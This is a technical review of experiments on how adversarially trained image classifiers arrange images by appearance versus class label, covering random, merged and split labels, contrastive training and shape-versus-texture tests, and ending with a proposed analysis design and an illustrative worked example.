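In *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2020) built three datasets with 11 classes each. They expected a classifier to be more robust when the distance between classes is large compared with the distance within them.

- **Style classes.** They edited photographs with ten presets from a photo program and kept the originals as an eleventh class. The label is the preset, so the same scene appears in all 11 classes, and members of one class are often further apart than members of different classes.
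- **Content classes.** These are 11 ordinary ImageNet classes, chosen so that accuracy on unaltered images is similar to that on the style classes.
- **Band classes.** These are images of random static. Pixel values in the first class lie between 0 and 23, in the second between 24 and 47, and so on.

Two images from the same band typically differ by about 10 levels per pixel value, and two from neighbouring bands by about 26.

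Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on each dataset, with 1,000 training images per class, and attacked each network with a single gradient step of varying strength. The band classifier kept the most accuracy under attack and the style classifier the least, which matches the order of the distance ratios. Making the bands overlap reduced robustness.

The band result is almost guaranteed, because a network can classify static by its average brightness, and an attack has to shift that average by about 12 levels to reach the midpoint between two bands. The comparison between style and content is more interesting, although the two tasks differ in much more than distance. The results suggest that networks become robust more easily when labels follow appearance. They don't show how a robust network arranges its outputs, because Li and colleagues used only standard training and did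 not measure output neighbours.

Their style dataset would still suit such a measurement. One could train a robust and a standard network on it and check whether the nearest neighbour of an edited beach photograph is the same beach with another preset or a different scene with the same preset. Style is also part of appearance, because presets change colour and contrast, so people would have to confirm that two versions of one beach look more alike than two scenes with the same preset.

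### Random labels

Random labels remove the link between appearance and class. Two nearly identical images of brown dogs may have the labels "ship" and "frog", and a network can fit both labels only by memorising them.

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, trained WideResNets on CIFAR-10 with either true or random labels, using the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. With true labels, both PGD training and TRADES reached almost 100% accuracy on the training images, attacked or not. With random labels, TRADES still came close to 100%, but PGD training failed to converge. Changing the architecture, the optimiser, the number of attack steps or the perturbation limit did not make it converge.

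One might take this failure as a sign that adversarial training resists an arrangement unrelated to appearance. Dong and colleagues trace it to unstable gradients instead. The worst-case alteration can change abruptly when the weights change slightly, and the gradient of the loss then changes abruptly too. TRADES avoids the problem because its loss includes the unaltered images, which the network learns first. PGD training also converged when they minimised

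$$(1-\gamma)\,L(f(x), y) + \gamma \max_{x'} L(f(x'), y)$$

and slowly raised $\gamma$ from 0 to 1. At $\gamma = 1$ this is ordinary adversarial training, so the difficulty lies in reaching a solution, not in whether one exists.

A real network can therefore give similar-looking training images different labels and still resist attacks on them, as the artificial function based on class distances does in theory.

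Dong and colleagues studied convergence and generalisation, not which images a network places near each other, but their TRADES network trained on random labels would be well suited to testing this on new images. Because the labels contain no information about appearance, any tendency to give look-alike test images similar logits would have to come from the architecture, the images and the training method. Comparison with a standard network trained on the same labels would show how much adversarial training adds to that tendency.

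Labels that conflict with appearance seem to make networks less robust on new images. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) describes experiments that flip the labels of randomly chosen training images. As more labels are flipped, error under attack rises sharply, while ordinary test error rises much more slowly. This is probably because a network that memorises a wrong label makes wrong predictions in a small region around that image. Few new images fall inside these regions, but an attacker can push many into them.

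Something similar may happen with correct labels. Dong and colleagues argue that a label such as "100% cat" is too confident for an attacked version of an ambiguous cat picture, and that memorising such labels late in training harms robustness. Which images are hard to fit seems to be a property of the dataset, since two separately trained networks ranked the training images by adversarial loss in much the same order (rank correlation 0.85). A ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 47.7% at its best checkpoint to 41.8% at the end of training. With an added term that kept predictions close to a running average of the network's own earlier ones, final accuracy was 49.6%.

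This fits the poor results of distillation from teachers taken late in training. A robust network seems to generalise better when its outputs do not match every training label exactly, but this does not show whether the remaining variation reflects visual similarity or just uncertainty.

### Merged and split labels

In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) tested whether a network still separates two classes when it learns only one label for both. They merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs (airplane with dog, automobile with frog, bird with horse, cat with ship, and deer with truck), trained a standard ResNet-18 on the five labels, and examined its penultimate layer.

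The merged labels happen to create the crossed design. Dogs and airplanes now share a label but look different, while dogs and cats have different labels and look fairly similar. For every two original classes $i$ and $j$, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu computed the average squared distance between their images,

$$D_{ij} = \underset{a \in i,\; b \in j}{\mathrm{mean}} \; \lVert R(a) - R(b) \rVert^2,$$

where $a$ runs over the images of class $i$, $b$ over those of class $j$, and $R$ is the penultimate representation. By the end of training, dogs were closer to airplanes than to cats, so the label dominated. But dogs were closer still to other dogs. This is the mixed arrangement, with class first and appearance second, in a network that had no adversarial training.

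The remaining structure was quite detailed. The researchers flattened each merged class with t-SNE, split it into two clusters without using the original labels, and trained a linear classifier on the result. It recognised the ten original classes with 93% accuracy on test images, about as well as a network trained on all ten labels. t-SNE builds its map from which points are close together, so this result is better evidence about neighbours than an ordinary linear classifier's accuracy would be. The structure remained after 1,000 epochs.

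The original classes separated less clearly when the classes merged under one label were similar. In a network trained on the 20 official superclasses of CIFAR-100, bicycles and motorcycles mixed with each other but stayed apart from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Crabs and lobsters also mixed. The original classes separated much better when the 100 classes were grouped at random instead. The network seems to arrange images by appearance, although bicycles and motorcycles are also related in meaning. Architecture matters too, because ResNet and DenseNet networks separated the original classes within the merged CIFAR-10 classes and VGG did not.

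Yang, Steinhardt and Hu also ran the reverse experiment, splitting each CIFAR-10 class at random into two labels. Early in training, the images formed 10 clusters instead of 20. By the end, the two halves of each class had moved apart but were still closer to each other than to other classes. A standard network can therefore keep similar-looking images fairly close even when they have different training labels.

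These results suggest that standard networks do not arrange images only by class, which counts against a sharp contrast with adversarially trained networks. The results apply only partly to the logits, because a network trained on five merged classes has just five logits, and the difference between dogs and airplanes may lie in directions of the penultimate layer that do not affect them.

An adversarially trained version of this experiment does not seem to exist, though it would be easy to run. In the standard network, the dog–airplane distance is smaller than the dog–cat distance. If adversarial training makes appearance influence distances more than labels do, the dog–airplane distance should become the larger of the two. If it only somewhat increases the influence of appearance, the dog–airplane distance should grow relative to the dog–cat distance but remain smaller. Either outcome is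 possible, since Su and colleagues found that robust networks still cluster their training images by label, only less tightly.

### Training without labels

Training can also leave out labels entirely. In contrastive learning, a network sees two randomly changed versions of each picture, such as two crops. It learns to give the two versions similar representations and to give other pictures different ones. A common form of the loss is

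$$-\log \frac{e^{s(u, v)/\tau}}{\sum_{w} e^{s(u, w)/\tau}},$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the representations of the two versions, $w$ runs over $v$ and the other pictures, $s$ is cosine similarity, and $\tau$ is a constant.

*Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2020) adds an attack that needs no class label. The attacker takes two versions of the same image and alters one within a small limit to maximise the contrastive loss, which makes the network's outputs for the two versions as different as possible. Training then pulls those outputs back together. *Adversarial Pretraining of Self-Supervised Deep Networks* (2022), a survey, describes a variant that pairs a single crop with its own attacked copy.

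If a contrastive network trained adversarially without class labels arranges images by appearance, the labels can't be the cause, but the attack may not be either. Contrastive learning already trains a network to judge which pictures are versions of each other, and DINO returns look-alikes from the wrong class without any adversarial training. A fair test would compare two contrastive networks that differ only in whether the attack was used in training. Many contrastive methods also alter colours at random, which teaches the network to ignore colour, so the images it places close together might match in shape but not in colour.

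*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* provides the best existing comparison of adversarial training with and without labels. For one vision-transformer encoder, agreement with human choices on NIGHTS rose from 85.1% to 91.1% without labels and 91.0% with them. For a larger encoder, it rose from 81.7% to 87.2% without labels and 89.1% with them. Most of the gain therefore does not need class labels, though NIGHTS only tests how pictures of the same kind of object are ranked by similarity.

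### Stylised and cue-conflict images

Other experiments change the pictures but keep the labels. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) introduced the two best-known sets, both made with style transfer, which repaints one picture with the textures of another. Stylized ImageNet gives each photograph a random texture but keeps its label. Cue-conflict images combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People mostly classify these images by shape, while standard ImageNet networks mostly classify them by texture.

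Robust networks are better at recognising stylised images. Utrera and colleagues report 20.1% accuracy on Stylized ImageNet for a robust ResNet-50 and 11.4% for a standard one. After fine-tuning on stylised images, the figures were 64.2% and 36.1%. (The text says that they retrained only the final layer, while the table's caption says three convolutional blocks.)

In *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?*, Itazuri, Fukuhara and colleagues (2019) found a smaller difference, 11.1% against 6.9%, with a robust ResNet-50 that they had trained against much weaker attacks. They also reversed the colours of ImageNet photographs around the average colour, as in a photographic negative. The robust network did worse on these images, with 23.3% against 32.4%. That gap of about nine points compares with only about four on ordinary photographs, so the robust network seems to depend more on the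 original colours and brightness. This result fits the colour matches in the CIFAR-10 neighbour figure better than any of the shape results do.

Itazuri and colleagues also removed detail from images in two ways. Blurring, which softens every edge, reduced the accuracy of both networks and left the gap between them about the same. A median filter removes fine texture but keeps strong edges, and after repeated filtering the robust network did better than the standard one.

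Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, ran the most careful of these comparisons. For each architecture, they altered only photographs that both the robust and the standard network classify correctly, which removes much of the problem of unequal accuracy. These are the results for ResNet-50:

| Altered photographs | Robust | Standard |
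|---|---|---|
| Cut into squares and scrambled | 34.5% | 58.0% |
| Stylised | 15.6% | 10.7% |
| Reduced to pure black and white | 53.9% | 17.0% |
| Silhouettes | 22.3% | 4.0% |

The robust network lost more accuracy than the standard one when scrambling destroyed the shape, and less when the other alterations removed texture. The paper calls the advantage on textureless images consistent, but its robust GoogLeNet scored 12.5% on stylised images, slightly below the standard GoogLeNet's 13.7%.

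Chen and colleagues measured how often networks classified cue-conflict images by shape rather than texture, excluding images where the network's output matched neither class. Averaged over three architectures, the share classified by shape was 67% for robust networks and 25% for standard networks.

### How much the shape results prove

A network's measured "shape bias" depends heavily on how researchers make the test images. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) tested one standard ResNet-50 on modified cue-conflict images. The network classified by shape 21.4% of the time on the original images, 66.3% after masking hid the texture outside the object, and 89.1% when the masked object was also much smaller. Comparing two networks on identical images is safer, although the size of the gap could still change with a different set.

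Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that style transfer leaves traces of shape in the texture, and that one cue often overwhelms the other. When they asked people to name the texture class, agreement was 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.73 for shape. Shape bias, the usual score, also doesn't measure how well a network recognises either cue. A network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same shape bias as one that gets 80% and 20%.

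Because the shape score is a ratio, a robust network's score might rise only because it chooses the texture class less often, not the shape class more often. The counts from Chen and colleagues rule this out. Their six networks chose the shape or the texture class on between 669 and 877 of 1,200 images. Even if every robust network had the lowest count and every standard network the highest, each robust network chose the shape class at least 437 times and each standard network at most 231 times. The same reasoning shows that the robust networks also chose the texture class less often.

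Another of Kim and colleagues' objections does apply. Chen and colleagues combined the 1,000 ImageNet probabilities into 16 broad classes, and the right class may score highest among these 16 even when the network's top prediction across all classes is something else. Across standard convolutional networks, Kim and colleagues found that accuracy for the shape class was 20% with the 16 classes and 4% with all classes. Their replacement test uses separate shape and texture images and scores a network by the rank of the correct class among all labels. This score uses more of the logits than the top prediction does.

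Robust networks therefore seem to rely more on shape and less on fine texture, and perhaps more on colour, which supports the idea that they use coarse visual cues. But all these experiments test which class a network chooses, and that reveals little about which images get similar outputs. Suppose two networks give the cat with elephant skin the logits (5, 4, 0) and (5, 0, 4) for cat, elephant and dog. Both classify it as a cat, which matches its shape, but its cosine similarity to an elephant with logits (0, 5, 0) is 0.62 in the first network and 0 in the second.

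Shape and texture are also both parts of appearance, so relying on shape does not show that a network arranges images by appearance rather than class. Shape usually determines the label in these datasets, so a network that classifies objects well would also rely on it. A more informative test would measure whether the logits of the cat with elephant skin are closer to those of photographs with a similar outline or to those of photographs with a similar surface, with separate comparisons for photographs of cats and of other animals.

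### A design that would settle the question

A better experiment can use ordinary test photographs, which already include similar-looking images with different labels, instead of artificial pictures. The main work is choosing the networks and the comparisons.

The networks should have the same architecture and similar accuracy on unaltered images, because mistakes change the label counts and accuracy can also affect the visual order itself. Kumar and Houlsby (2022), in *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?*, found that among modern standard classifiers, the more accurate ones agreed less with human judgements of similarity. ResNets trained for fewer than five epochs matched those judgements as well as the best earlier networks trained directly on them. A robust network might therefore seem to sort images more by appearance partly because it is a less accurate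 classifier. Comparing it with standard networks that were stopped early or made smaller would show how much of the effect this explains. Using both kinds would help, because early stopping also changes the length of training.

The next step is to keep only photographs that both networks classify correctly, and to subtract the mean of each logit vector from its entries. To compare distances between networks, one should also divide each distance by the average for its network, so that small logits are not mistaken for tight clusters.

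People should then rate how alike pairs of photographs look, scoring colour and shape separately, with instructions to ignore what the object is. A perceptual metric could extend the ratings to many more pairs, but one built on a classifier's features may reintroduce class information. The metric would need checking against the human ratings, especially for pairs with different labels.

Finally, the analysis has to separate pairs with the same label from pairs with different labels. Let $V_{ij}$ be the visual distance between two photographs and $D_{ij}$ the distance between their logits. Within each class $c$, one computes

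$$\rho_c = \mathrm{corr}(V_{ij}, D_{ij}) \quad \text{over pairs with } y_i = y_j = c,$$

and for each pair of classes $c$ and $c'$,

$$\rho_{cc'} = \mathrm{corr}(V_{ij}, D_{ij}) \quad \text{over pairs with } y_i = c,\; y_j = c'.$$

Pooling all pairs of images with different labels would be a mistake, because some classes are closer together than others. *DAFA* (2024) measured distances between classes in a robust CIFAR-10 classifier and found birds closest to deer, then horses, then trucks. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) found that related ImageNet classes form similar groups across many supervised classifiers. Birds also look more like deer than like trucks, so the pooled pairs would show a correlation between visual similarity and closeness in the outputs even if a network placed all images of a class at the same point.

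These correlations need a baseline because each photograph appears in many pairs, so the pairs are not independent. One way to get a baseline is to shuffle the logit vectors among photographs of the same class and recalculate the correlations. This keeps the arrangement of classes but removes any link between a logit vector and the appearance of its individual photograph.

The most direct test uses sets of three images: a reference, such as a brown dog; a similar-looking image from another class, such as a brown cat; and a different-looking image from the same class, such as a white poodle. The result is the share of sets in which the reference's logits are closer to those of the similar-looking image than to those of the same-class image. If adversarially trained networks arrange images by visual similarity, this share should be higher for them than for matched standard networks.

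### A worked example

The table below uses invented data to show why the analysis within labels matters. The reference photograph shows a brown dog on a lawn. Visual distance runs from 0 (identical) to 10 (completely different). The other columns rank the eight photographs by how close their logits are to the reference's, with 1 as the nearest.

| Photograph | Visual distance | Network A | Network B | Network C |
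|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another brown dog on a lawn | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Brown dog on a beach | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Black Great Dane | 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| White poodle in snow | 7 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Brown cat on a lawn | 4 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Brown cat indoors | 6 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Black cat indoors | 8 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| White cat in snow | 10 | 7 | 8 | 8 |

In networks A and B, the four nearest neighbours are the same four dogs. Their average visual distance is 4, compared with 5.5 for all eight photographs, so in both networks the neighbours look more like the reference than a random choice would. The other measures tell the networks apart:

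| Measure | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with visual distance, all photographs | 0.45 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Rank correlation, dogs only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rank correlation, cats only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cat closer than a dog that looks less similar | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Network A has a positive overall correlation only because dogs look more like the reference than cats do. The correlation disappears within each label, so network A orders the images by class and not by visual similarity. In network B, the correlation remains within each label, which confirms that visual similarity affects the order, but the network still places every dog ahead of every cat. Only network C places similar-looking images from another class ahead of less similar dogs, as the robust network in the CIFAR-10 figure appears to do.

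Trucks look least like a dog, so if network A placed them furthest away, adding them to the list would make its arrangement seem even more based on visual similarity. If network C had mistaken the two brown cats for dogs, restricting the analysis to correctly classified photographs would remove both cats from the table.
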